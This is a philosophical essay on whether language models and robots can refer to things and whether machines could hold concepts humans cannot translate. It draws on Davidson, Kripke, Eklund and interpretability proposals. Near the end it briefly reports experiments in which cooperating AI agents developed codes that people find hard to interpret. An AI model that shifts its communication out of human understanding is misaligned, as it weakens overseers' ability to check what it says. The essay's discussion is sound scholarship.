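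Unlike Swampman, a trained language model has a history, namely its training. On some theories of content, its states would still represent nothing. Teleosemantics explains what a state represents by the state's function, which it often traces to natural selection, and language models did not evolve. But our ideas about iPads did not evolve either, since iPads, as *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever notes, played no part in our evolution, although we care greatly about them. An acceptable theory must therefore allow functions to come from learning too. Language models have certainly learned, so the remaining question is whether learning from text about ice can connect a word with ice.

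### Borrowed reference

Davidson says that a thought about squid must "somehow" trace back to squid, which leaves some room for indirect connections. Plenty of people who have never seen a squid can wonder how many arms it has. The man among the cogs, however, had not even heard of dogs.

The main rival to Davidson's account starts from externalism, the view that what a thinker means depends partly on the thinker's links with the world. Hilary Putnam argued for it in 1975 by imagining Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes the same as H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, an Earth woman and her twin associate the same things with the word "water". Yet her word refers to H₂O and her twin's refers to XYZ, because those are the liquids their communities have been talking about. By the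 same reasoning, the twins of the fisherman and the child would be thinking about frozen XYZ when they judged that the "ice" was too thin.

Davidson accepted this argument and credited Putnam with the reasoning about the cogs. He and his rivals are therefore all externalists, but they disagree about whether the links must run through the thinker's own experience.

The philosopher Saul Kripke's account of names suggests that a speaker can refer to something without having met it or having accurate beliefs about it. On this account, somebody gives a thing a name, the name passes from speaker to speaker, and later speakers refer to whatever was first given the name. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate this with a student called Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete."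 In fact, Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though the only substantial thing he believes about "Peano" fits Gödel. Luke has never met either man, and his beliefs can't be what connects the name with Peano, so the connection must come from the name's history.

Putnam added that speakers rely on experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech," the statement is still false, because the speaker's word "beech" refers to the trees experts use it for.

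Mandelkern and Linzen use this idea to answer a common objection about language models. The objection is that a model receives only strings of symbols, and symbols alone can't determine what they refer to. They reply that the strings have histories. People used "Peano" to refer to Peano when they wrote the text the model trained on, and the model, like Luke, doesn't need access to that history for its word to refer to him. In their view, the word's reference depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers who use the name for Peano. They think fluent conversation is some evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have a decisive argument.

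Davidson would presumably say that Luke has borrowed only one name, whereas the model has borrowed all its words. Luke has met people, read numbers and sat in classrooms, so he has at least some idea of what a mathematician is. Davidson says that nobody understands a language without many connections between their words and their own experience. To meet this objection, Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that shows text and sends messages directly from his brainwaves. In time he writes things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." They expect most people would say that he has joined our community and is referring to Peano.

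They are probably right about the reaction. But Izzy is a human who wants to get out, and we may think his words refer to things because we assume he has wishes and intentions like ours. The case makes it doubtful that isolation alone prevents a speaker from referring, but it doesn't help us decide whether an isolated speaker that may want nothing can refer.

Cappelen and Dever go further and leave the speaker's mental states out of their account of reference. They think that existing theories of reference include too many assumptions specific to humans, and that philosophers should remove these before applying the theories to machines. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, quote the resulting principle that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. If most of what a model has stored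 under "Peano" comes ultimately from Peano, its word denotes him, even if much of that information is false.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of what the model has stored under that name, the name will refer to the boxer even when the model is telling some other Muhammad his credit score. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a model, like a person, need not keep everything about every Muhammad in one file. A more serious problem is that most effects do not represent their causes, as smoke doesn't denote fire. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes a related argument against externalists in general, that an inherited history may explain how a model's words connect with earlier human uses but doesn't fully explain what reference is.

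### Parrots and photocopiers

A parrot that has learned "Peano was Italian" from its owner is also linked to Peano by a chain. If the chain is enough for reference, the parrot refers to Peano. If the parrot doesn't refer to him, reference requires something more, which the model may also lack.

One candidate is an intention. Kripke himself said that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people they heard it from. If I hear of Napoleon and decide to give the name to my pet aardvark, I am not referring to the emperor when I use it for the aardvark. Millière and Buckner note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that Putnam required something similar for words like "water", which a speaker must intend to use for the same kind of stuff as other speakers do.

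Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, because small children refer to things without ever thinking about reference or linguistic communities. They leave open whether language models can have intentions that slight.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's words can't mean what ours mean. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. They think most people would still call her statement false, which suggests that her intention, not her listeners' interpretation, fixed the meaning of "bat." They hold that a model has no intention that could fix a meaning. It converts "bat" into the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text concerns, so nothing inside it picks out one meaning. Even when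 a model answers a question about flying mammals with a remark about bats, they say, there is no fact about what its word means, and we supply a meaning as we might for a line that an ant happened to trace in the sand.

The claim about the numbers is correct only for the start of the process, before attention brings in the surrounding words. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) contrasts current models with older systems that kept one fixed list of numbers for "bank", whether the text was about rivers or money. By the later layers of a current model, "bat" can have quite different activations in a passage on mammals and a passage on cricket. This matters because Hattiangadi and Schoubye require little for an implicit intention, roughly that an inner representation with the right content explains the words that come out. The fixed starting list doesn't rule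 out such representations, and finding out whether models have them takes research on their internals.

They also argue that a model would learn the same weights from a language with the same patterns of words as English but very different meanings, so its outputs can't depend on what the words mean. But something similar is true of people on Twin Earth. The two women are the same inside, apart from the water in their bodies, yet their words refer to different things. An externalist should expect that what is inside a speaker doesn't fully determine what the speaker's words refer to.

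One can also accept that the parrot's words refer but deny that this is much of an achievement. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, take this approach to photocopiers. If a page of a Shakespeare biography blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied by accident, the name on the copies still refers to Shakespeare. They call this derivative meaning, because it depends on what an author meant by the original.

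Unlike a photocopier, a language model also writes sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald explain how such sentences could have meaning by comparing two simpler programs. The first copies single words at random from a library. Its words refer, but if they happen to form "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the result is an accident, like a sand dune in the shape of a sentence. The second copies a whole sentence and replaces the name with a different one. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but still meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the grammar of the original. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models are sensitive to features of their training text in a similar but much more complicated way, so even their new sentences can inherit meaning.

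Models also seem to use newly invented names for newly created things. Such a name can't inherit its reference from the training text, because nobody there used it for that thing. Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest explanation may be that the model has beliefs and intentions of a limited kind. That follows if a system has beliefs and intentions whenever they explain its behaviour well, a view they trace partly to Davidson. Davidson, however, would also have wanted to know what the system had been in contact with.

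Grindrod tries to show that a language model's outputs can mean more than a photocopy does, even with no intention behind them. He adapts the philosopher Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a name. Producers can meet the person or thing named and add new information about it, while consumers only take up the information that already goes with the name. We are all consumers of the name "Aristotle", but we still use it with its full meaning. Grindrod suggests that a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. This modifies Evans's view, because Evans thought that users of a name must intend to take part in the practice of using it.

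The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that people keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, and that the word gets its meaning from this history of use, not from the state of mind of whoever utters it. An ant's line in the sand is not part of such a history. Grindrod argues that a language model's output is, because the model has in effect analysed why people used the word where they did, and this analysis helps to explain why it outputs the word now. The output of a program that only picks the word that most often follows the last one would not be part of that history.

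These accounts distinguish the model from the parrot by what each can do with a word. A model can say what Peano studied, whether he could have met Napoleon and what follows if he was Italian, while the parrot can't. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a view, defended by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, that most of a concept's meaning lies in such relations to other concepts. This seems natural for "justice", "quark" or "prime number". For "ice" the relations may not be enough, since they are the same on Twin Earth. But borrowed reference could link the word to frozen water, and the model's use of the word could supply the rest of its meaning. On that combined view, the model's sentence, the fisherman's sentence and the parrot's squawk could all have the same content, but the parrot, unlike the model, would have little claim to be thinking it.

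Borrowing meaning may not be enough. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that an inner state can carry information about something, as a thermometer's mercury does about heat, without representing it. To represent it, the system must also have a history that gives it the function of getting the world right. They think that training a model on human feedback, which can reward true answers, may provide such a history. Grindrod finds it odd that such a minor stage of training should determine whether a model's words have meaning, since models were producing impressive text before it. But a small stage of training can still be important. Someone who has memorised a phrasebook can learn from a few hours of correction when its phrases are true.

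### Models that handle things

All of this concerns models that work only with text. Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing*, concludes that even sophisticated language models fail to meet Davidson's requirement that thinkers communicate about a world they share. That conclusion is less secure now that such models help control robots.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, one part of the system plans what to do from instructions and camera video, and another generates the commands that move the robot. A general language model, Gemini 4 Argon, supervises the robot's decisions. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a pilot on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins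 of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car required. It succeeded 96% of the time and corrected gaps in the trays without help. In the laboratory, DeepMind tried the system on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette.

A judge in that factory has the evidence that Turing's judge lacked. She can ask for a bracket, see which object the robot reaches for, then move the bracket and ask again. She may learn as much from the robot's failures as from its successes. If it picks up the wrong part, she can find out whether it confused two kinds of bracket or merely fumbled. An interpreter needs to distinguish a false belief from a clumsy movement, and she could do this by watching the robot for long enough, but not from its success rate alone.

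Watching the robot would not have fully satisfied Davidson, since his computer with the dog sensor also responds correctly to what is in front of it. He would have asked how the robot came to respond correctly. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that the training combined real demonstrations, thousands of simulated trials and 5,000 hours of touch data that different robots can share. The demonstrations look like the kind of history Davidson wanted, because real objects helped shape the responses. The simulated trials look more like a history with cogs. A simulated bracket behaves like a bracket but isn't one, so by Davidson's reasoning, a robot trained only on simulations might be making a mistake when it applied the word to a piece of metal. However, Gemini 4 Argon builds the simulations from camera recordings of real scenes, so they are connected to the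 things they imitate in a way that cogs are not connected to dogs.

Robots also complicate the idea that each thinker needs a history of its own. Engineers can copy a trained system into a new robot that has never touched anything. Like Swampman, who was created by a chance bolt of lightning, the new robot starts with abilities it did not acquire through its own dealings with the world, but its abilities come from another machine's experience with brackets. If a thought about brackets only has to trace back somehow to brackets, the copy seems able to have one. If each thinker must have done its own learning, as Davidson sometimes suggests, the copy has to handle a few brackets first, which would take minutes.

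Contact with brackets does not give a robot contact with ice. Its word "ice" would still be borrowed, like Luke's "Peano", though the robot would no longer have borrowed all its words. People also have direct experience of only some of the things they talk about, and nobody has said how large that share must be. A robot that had drilled through the ice on a few dozen lakes and seen where it gave way would have about as good a claim to the word as the fisherman.

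## Whether a machine could have thoughts we cannot translate

A robot that had drilled through the ice on a few dozen lakes might sort ice in a way no fisherman does, treating two sheets as the same kind although people can see nothing they have in common. If the robot had thoughts about ice of that kind, they might have alien content, meaning content that humans do not or cannot express. Davidson, who held that a human must be able to interpret any thinker, argued sixteen years before his essay on Turing that the idea of a thoroughly alien way of thinking makes no sense.

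### Davidson against untranslatable languages

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, attacked a view popular among linguists, philosophers and historians of science. They held that each culture or period organises experience with its own system of categories, or conceptual scheme, and that some schemes differ so much that the beliefs of one have no counterparts in another. Davidson noticed that people who hold this view seem to have little trouble describing the other scheme. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf thought Hopi and English could not be "calibrated" with each other, but he used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant. The historian Thomas Kuhn held that scientists before and after a scientific revolution live in different worlds, but he described the earlier world in the later vocabulary.

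Davidson began with total failure of translation, where we could translate no significant part of a language. A quick argument against it is that we could have no evidence that noises nobody can interpret are speech. Davidson thought the conclusion was true, but that this argument does little more than make translatability part of the definition of a language. His longer argument runs roughly as follows:

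1. People have different conceptual schemes only if their languages do not translate into each other.
2. So a wholly different scheme would need a language that we could recognise as a language without being able to translate it.
3. We could recognise it only by its relation to the world or to experience, and the relations that philosophers suggest are of two kinds: the language organises the world or experience, or it fits them.
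4. A language can organise only a collection of separate things. If it organises the things that we talk about, we can translate much of it.
5. To fit all possible evidence is simply to be true. So the alien language would have to be largely true but untranslatable.
6. We do not understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation.
7. Therefore we cannot make sense of a wholly different scheme.

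Davidson supports the fourth step with an analogy to a closet. Someone can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but would be baffled if told to leave those alone and organise the closet itself. In the same way, a language organises the world by sorting things such as lakes and dogs. The same is true of experience, which consists of events such as losing a button or feeling warm that we tell apart by familiar principles. A believer in alien schemes can reply that aliens may divide the world into things we never pick out. Davidson's argument shows that we could not describe such a division, but this does not establish that nobody could use one.

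The sixth step relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who proposed a test for theories of truth. For each sentence of a language, the theory must yield a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white." The second half of that statement translates the German sentence into the language of the theory. Davidson concludes that we don't understand truth apart from translation, and so could not recognise a language as true if we could not translate it. This is the weakest step, because even though nobody could write a theory of truth for a language they cannot translate, sentences in that language could still be true. Davidson claims only that Tarski's test "suggests" an important feature of truth.

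People can also have good evidence that something is language before they can translate it. The signs on the Linear B tablets from Bronze Age Crete recurred in regular groups alongside numerals, so scholars treated them as writing for about fifty years before Michael Ventris deciphered them in 1952. Their evidence would have been just as good if every attempt to translate the tablets had failed, even if, as Davidson could say, they were betting on an eventual translation.

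We could also reach an untranslatable language through a chain of translations. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them. The same doubt would arise if we used one language model to interpret another.

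With a machine that people use, translation is more likely to fail partially, so that we can translate much of its output but not all. For these cases Davidson relies on the principle of charity. He imagines that you and a friend see a ketch sail by, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two kinds of boat differ in where the smaller mast stands. Your friend may have mistaken the boat for a yawl, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, it is more likely that he uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You know only that he accepts the sentence as true, which depends on both what he means by it and what he believes about the boat, so you have to assume something about one to work out the other.

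An interpreter who starts from nothing therefore has to assume general agreement, and can find particular disagreements only against that background. When someone rejects a sentence we all accept, we can decide that they have either a different belief or a different concept. Davidson thinks there is no clear line between the two, and that neither evidence nor any general principle could force us to say the difference is one of belief. He concludes that we could never have grounds for thinking that other people's concepts or beliefs were radically unlike ours. He thinks it would be equally wrong to say that all speakers share one scheme, because if it makes no sense to say that schemes differ, it also makes no sense to say that they are the same.

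The media theorist Shane Denson applies this argument to language models in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*. He is replying to the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi, who suggested that a model has no access to the outside world and builds a self-contained world of its own from text. Denson argues that we can recognise a model's false statements as mistakes only because we understand most of its other statements, and understand them as being about the world we live in. Nobody can translate the lists of numbers inside the model, its activations, into English. Denson does not count this as a failure of translation, because we have no more reason to call the numbers a language than to call a brain's electrical and chemical activity one. He may be right, but if the fisherman's brain activity can have content without being a language, perhaps a model's activations can too. In that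 case, understanding the model's output doesn't guarantee that we could express all the content of the activations that produced it.

### The people who stay nine years old

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson with the example of people who have a permanent mental age of nine and cannot understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem about the limits of proof. Suppose one of them wonders whether there are truths that people like him could never grasp. A companion who reasons as Davidson does tells him that this makes no sense, because their idea of truth does not extend beyond what they can translate. The companion is wrong, since we know some of those truths. If this reasoning fails for them, we cannot safely use it to rule out thinkers who grasp truths that we never could.

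Nagel considered Davidson's view a kind of idealism, the doctrine that what exists depends in some way on minds. *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist* states the thesis Nagel had in mind: necessarily, if something exists, then there could be someone who counts as one of us and conceives that it exists. On this reading, people count as one of us if their mental capacities are neither much greater nor much less than Nagel's own. Edward observes that Nagel never defines "us", though Nagel clearly excludes people whose mental age stays at nine.

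Davidson has a fair reply about total failure of translation. The nine-year-olds can translate most of what we say, because we also talk about dogs, lunch and thin ice. When we turn to Gödel's theorem, they can tell that we are still talking because we are the same speakers and use some of the same words. So the example doesn't show that they could recognize a language if they understood none of it.

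The example of the nine-year-olds does pose a problem for what Davidson says about partial failure. He thought that no clear line separates a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. But the nine-year-olds don't disagree with us about Gödel's theorem, because they have no opinion about it, and no reinterpretation of our words would give them one. They lack the concepts. We could likewise lack the concepts to understand a machine that talked sensibly about ordinary things and then went on to something else.

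The people in Nagel's example never grow up, whereas an ordinary child will learn new concepts. Languages acquire new concepts too. English in 1600 had no word for voltage, but nobody would call voltage an alien concept for that reason. Davidson's conclusion is much easier to accept if "translatable" covers anything that a future English could express, but Nagel's example concerns a limit that no amount of teaching would remove.

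### A factor nobody can name

Cappelen and Dever describe two ways in which an AI system might come to have alien content. In their example of the first, lifespans in a community have been getting shorter and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports, social media and traffic records, and identifies a crucial factor. It lists some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure as instances of the factor. The factor might be a disease that nobody has named. But it might also cut across our categories of disease, weather and violence, so that we would hardly know what sort of thing to look for.

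We would at least know that the system was classifying things, and we might learn its category from enough examples. We would not have this help in their other example, where a map-making system is free to redesign its own methods. It adopts projections that seem less and less natural to us, abandons ordinary geometry, and combines spatial, temporal and political relations in one scheme. Each symbol's meaning comes to depend on the others. Eventually, we might not recognise the result as a map.

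Cappelen and Dever point out that a system could output an English sentence without meaning what the sentence means in English. If GPT-3, an early language model, meant anything by its sentences, it might have meant something that is neither true nor false, such as a rule for adjusting probabilities.

A follower of Davidson will say that radical interpretation always yields some translation. Cappelen and Dever give two reasons to doubt this. First, we might see that a system sorts things intelligently but have no category of our own that sorts them the same way. Second, and more important in their view, an interpreter looks for beliefs and desires, or for rational action or knowledge, and an AI system might have none of these.

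The factor behind the falling lifespans illustrates the sorting problem. Davidson could answer that we have a good part of a translation once we can see which things the system groups together. That is true, but we can't determine from a list of instances alone what they have in common, and without knowing that, we can't tell which new cases belong on the list.

The absence of beliefs and desires is harder to use against Davidson. He would conclude that a system without them means nothing, not that it means something alien. Cappelen and Dever therefore need to explain why such a system has any content. They illustrate the difficulty with an example in which Alex claims that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions and takes part in no conventions. Alex answers that rocks acquire meaning in their own way, from the position of their quartz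 crystals.

We should not accept this, and Cappelen and Dever explain why by comparing content to a recession. A recession is a slowdown in economic activity, so creatures without money or banks could have one if their bartering slowed down, but not merely because they all needed haircuts. Similarly, an alien state counts as content only if it does something like what content does for us, such as allowing us to assess whether a system's actions and its steps from one state to the next make sense. This partly supports Davidson, because even on Cappelen and Dever's account we can recognise alien content only if we find something familiar in what it does. They would, however, keep looking for that similarity at ever more abstract levels.

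### Bridging and integration

If a machine did have alien content, we might still be able to deal with it. One remedy, which Cappelen and Dever call bridging, is to find a content of ours that plays a similar role. Sometimes the two contents overlap, as when a description of a painting conveys some of what the painting shows but leaves out much of it.

Bridges are also possible between contents of different kinds. "Ouch" expresses pain, whereas "I am in pain" reports it. Only the report can be true or false, but a listener who treats one as the other will usually do well enough. Expressivist philosophers think that moral sentences work rather like "ouch". An opponent who thinks all sentences describe the world can still make sense of an expressivist's "Murder is wrong" by pairing it with "I am against murder." Cappelen and Dever call the result communication*, where the asterisk marks that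 it falls short of shared content. In the case of the falling lifespans, the phrase "whatever is shortening lives here" might serve as a bridge. It would help doctors use the system's warnings without telling them what the system had found.

They think the remedy could matter for safety. An instruction never to injure a human being is of little use to a system that has no concept of injury. Its designers could instead look for a concept the system does have that depends on facts about human flourishing, and use that concept in the instruction.

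The other remedy is integration, in which we acquire the machine's concept for ourselves. The easiest method seems to be to introduce a new word and defer to the machine about what it means. Cappelen and Dever's example is "gloobish", and they distinguish two kinds of deference:

- In semantic deference, the deferring is part of what the word means. To call something gloobish is to say that it has whatever feature the system is picking out when it flashes a red light.
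- In metasemantic deference, the deferring gives the word its meaning but is not part of that meaning. If the system is in fact picking out a property P, "gloobish" simply means P.

Suppose the system monitors lakes, and its red light flashes at some of the ice. The fisherman says, "This ice would have been gloobish even if nobody had built the machine." With semantic deference he is wrong, because without the machine there would be no feature it picks out. With metasemantic deference he may well be right, because the ice would still have had property P.

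Semantic deference is easy but does little to help us understand what a machine means. Cappelen and Dever note that someone who knows no Greek could stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean. They would then have a word for that meaning but still not know what it was. Metasemantic deference would add the machine's concept to our language, but it is harder to achieve. Among people, deferring to someone may require respecting them and thinking they know more about the subject, and a machine may know nothing. It is also unclear whether the kind of deference that passes meanings between humans would work with a machine.

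The earlier question about borrowed reference was whether a model can use "Peano" to refer to Peano because people did, but here the fisherman borrows from the machine. If Luke can refer to Peano after reading one false sentence about him, the fisherman can probably refer to gloobishness after watching a light, though he still could not recognise gloobish ice without it.

### How strange a language could be

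The philosopher Matti Eklund thinks that these examples involve very different amounts of strangeness. Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, finds three grades of difference in Cappelen and Dever's discussion:

- **Odd predicates.** Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" applies to things that are green and observed before some future time, and to things that are blue and not observed before then. A language could have simple words for many such properties, including some that people would find too strange to learn.
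- **Unfamiliar logical categories.** "The lake is frozen" combines a term for a thing with a predicate that says something about it. A language might be built from parts of some other kind.
- **Sentences without truth conditions.** Instead of describing a way the world could be, a language's sentences might express something like constraints on probabilities.

Eklund is sure that a language could have odd predicates, but he doesn't call such a language alien, because it still ascribes properties to things. By this standard, the unnamed factor behind the falling lifespans isn't alien either, although it is the most realistic of the AI examples. IAI's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, in which Eklund introduces his 2024 book on the subject, includes an example from the writer Jorge Luis Borges, who imagined a language without nouns. In it, "The moon rose above the river" becomes "upward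 behind the onstreaming it mooned". Eklund finds this language strange but not alien, since verbs are a familiar category.

For the two greater kinds of difference, Eklund asks whether the invented languages represent anything and, if so, whether they are really alien. A language in which "Socrates Plato" is a complete sentence may only look alien, because its speakers might have a rule that two names side by side mean that the people named are identical. The sentence would then mean that Socrates is Plato, which is false but ordinary. Similarly, "Mortal senile wise" could mean that something is mortal, senile and wise.

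The philosopher Agustín Rayo devised a more sophisticated case, in which all the symbols belong to one category and strings of them correspond to sets of possible worlds, or ways things could be. Eklund replies that it is easy to construct things we can match with sets of possible worlds. Something more may be needed to make them representations, and even then the language may be less alien than it looks. On one possible test, which Eklund is not sure he accepts, the language is alien only on the surface if its users always convert its sentences into thoughts about things and their properties.

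Despite these doubts, Eklund believes that alien languages are possible. He admits that his belief rests on the question "why not?" and on his rejection of particular arguments against it, rather than on any of the examples. Davidson claimed that nobody could understand how any sentence works without understanding predication, and David Lewis claimed that a theory of meaning must deal with truth conditions. Eklund thinks both were generalising from the languages they knew. A theory could, for example, explain the meaning of a sentence by what would prove it and leave truth out.

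Asking "why not?" is a reasonable challenge to anyone who claims to have shown that alien languages are impossible, but it gives us no reason to expect one from a machine. For that, Eklund turns to an argument by Gabe Dupre, who follows the linguist Noam Chomsky in thinking that people learn language with the help of inborn structures specific to language. Deep learning, the method behind language models, uses general learning mechanisms instead. A model might therefore produce ordinary English sentences that have a quite different structure from ours, or no structure of that kind. Eklund calls this speculation, and allows that it may be most reasonable to give the sentences their usual meaning. He finds it more plausible that a language AI systems developed for themselves would be unlike ours.

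Richardson argues in *How to Speak an Alien Language* (2026) that no language is alien in Eklund's sense, because we can always piggyback on it. If we overheard angels using the word "flurg", we could stipulate that our word F refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund had considered this move in his book and objected that we would refer to the same thing as the angels without representing it in the same way. We could likewise let the letter "A" mean that Socrates is wise, but the letter wouldn't display a person and a property as the sentence does.

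Richardson replies that we can stipulate the structure too. We could let the crossbar of the "A" stand for Socrates and the rest of the letter stand for being wise, and we could likewise stipulate that F has whatever logical form "flurg" has. He grants that this may be hard or even impossible in practice. Even if it worked, he thinks, we would probably not understand F as the angels understand "flurg". We could understand it indirectly, by knowing that it means what their word does, but we might be unable to understand it directly, by hearing it and simply thinking what it expresses. On Richardson's account, a language is alien if understanding it directly requires mental abilities that human languages don't call for.

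This is more relevant to shared thought than a definition that mentions only language. Nagel's nine-year-olds could use "Gödel's theorem" to mean whatever logicians call by that name, and say truly that it is hard to prove. They would be talking about the theorem but still couldn't think it through. If a machine had thoughts that we could name but not think, we would be in their position.

### Looking for alien states inside models

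Whether any existing model has such thoughts is partly an empirical question. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, September 2026) proposes looking for inner states that a model uses but that no adequate human concept describes. It defines xeno-representations as the distinctions that a model represents and uses but that people cannot adequately relate to their own concepts. The aim is to find out whether any exist.

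They begin with an argument from counting:

1. At any point in its processing, a model is in some internal state, given by a list of activations.
2. Every way of dividing the possible states into two groups is a possible distinction. Three states allow 2³ = 8 distinctions, and N states allow 2^N.
3. A description is a finite string of characters from a fixed alphabet. We can put all such strings in a single numbered list, for example by length and then alphabetically.
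4. If there are infinitely many possible states, Georg Cantor's theorem implies that no numbered list can include every distinction.
5. Therefore some possible distinctions have no finite description.

Cantor's reasoning is easy to follow in this case. Pick a different state for each description in the list. Then form a new group that includes the first state only if the first description leaves it out, includes the second state only if the second description leaves it out, and so on. The new group differs from every group on the list in at least one state, so no description on the list picks it out. (The recipe is not itself on the list, because it depends on what every description in the language picks out, and the language cannot define that without contradiction.)

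Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a model running on one has only finitely many states. In principle we could describe any distinction by listing the states on one side of it, but the list might be extremely long. Even 50 units that are each on or off have 2^50 states, or about a quadrillion. Describing almost any division of those states into two groups would take about 140 terabytes.

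The mathematics is correct, but we can learn very little from it about what models represent. Pierucci and colleagues stress that most of these distinctions are arbitrary and that no model need use them. In fact, no real model uses the distinctions that have no finite description. A real model is a finite file of weights with a program to run it, and together these are a finite description of every distinction the model uses, though nobody could take in that description.

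The argument applies equally to brains. The fisherman's brain, like the lake, has far more possible states than there are English sentences of readable length, but nobody concludes that the fisherman has thoughts no human could express, let alone that the lake does. The argument compares every distinction one could draw between a machine's internal states with everything people can describe. Showing that machines have concepts we lack would require comparing the distinctions machines actually use with the ones people use, which counting possible states can't do.

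A better reason for the search is that existing methods would probably miss such states. Researchers often begin with a human concept such as truthfulness, collect examples with and without it, and look for a difference in the activations. This method can only find what they already have a word for. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question of why we have seen no aliens in so large a universe. Perhaps the states inside models seem familiar because researchers look mainly for familiar ones. But models learn mostly from human writing, so there is good reason to expect, as Pierucci and colleagues accept, that much of what they represent really is familiar.

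They suggest that a candidate for an untranslatable thought should meet three conditions. First, researchers can find the state repeatedly in a defined range of contexts. Second, changing it alters the model's later processing or behaviour in a way that random changes of similar size do not. Third, attempts to put it into words give poor or inconsistent results, even though the state is stable. A state could meet the first two conditions before anyone had an idea what it meant.

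The condition about words is the hardest to apply, because a description may fail through the shortcomings of the people describing. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a state that becomes active for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, a late branch that changes a program's result, and a picture whose apparent subject turns out to be part of the background. They concede that "an expectation that is later revised" comes close to covering all five, but suggest that the model may be tracking something more exact. If so, people who studied enough examples might learn to recognise it too. That would be a case of integration, and humans would then have a concept for the state.

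One of the paper's stranger examples is the point halfway between the activations for love and for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which can be computed because both are lists of numbers. Pierucci and colleagues say this point would matter only if the model used it in a stable way. They call their examples hypothetical and report no state, in any model, that has passed the test, so the paper's contribution is a proposal for how to search for one.

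Some of the best-known machine discoveries so far have been expressed in human terms. Pierucci and colleagues mention the solution that OpenAI announced in September 2026 to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About ten thousand AI agents worked on it together, and the result came with a version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Such a proof may be too long for anyone to hold in mind, but a reader can follow each step in terms that mathematicians already use. We are therefore better placed than the nine-year-olds, who lack the concepts they would need.

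Machines that communicate mainly with one another may be more likely to have thoughts we cannot translate. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which agents trained to cooperate developed codes that worked almost perfectly for them but that people found hard to interpret. In another experiment, agents that began with human language drifted away from it when their training rewarded only success at the task. These results show that machines can develop opaque ways of communicating, but they are not yet evidence of alien content, because the content of a message we cannot decode may be ordinary.

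## Whether human thought needs a human body and way of life

In his later philosophy, Ludwig Wittgenstein looked for the meaning of words in the way people use them. He suggested that a very different way of life, like an unfamiliar code, might keep us from understanding a speaker. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he remarked that if a lion could talk, we wouldn't be able to understand it. A language model is in some respects further from us than a lion is, because it has no body and no childhood.

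### The talking lion

*God, Lions, and Englishwomen* (Schroeder, 2018) explains that philosophers disagree about what Wittgenstein meant when he said that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker thought that a lion's life is too far from ours for any noise it made to count as speech. Hans-Johann Glock thought that lions could have a language of growls and roars, but that we could never learn it because their way of life is so alien. On both readings, understanding a speaker requires shared practices. To know what "I promise" means, for example, one has to know that people rely on promises, resent broken ones and excuse a few.

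Schroeder thinks Wittgenstein was referring to shared reactions. Wittgenstein wrote that we couldn't understand the lion, not that we couldn't understand its language. In one manuscript, he added that someone could express everything within him and still puzzle us. The lion, he wrote, gets angry where we see no reason for it, while "what excites us leaves him unmoved". Schroeder's example is a male lion that takes over a pride and kills the previous male's cubs. Hearing the lion say that it was about to kill them would hardly help us understand it.

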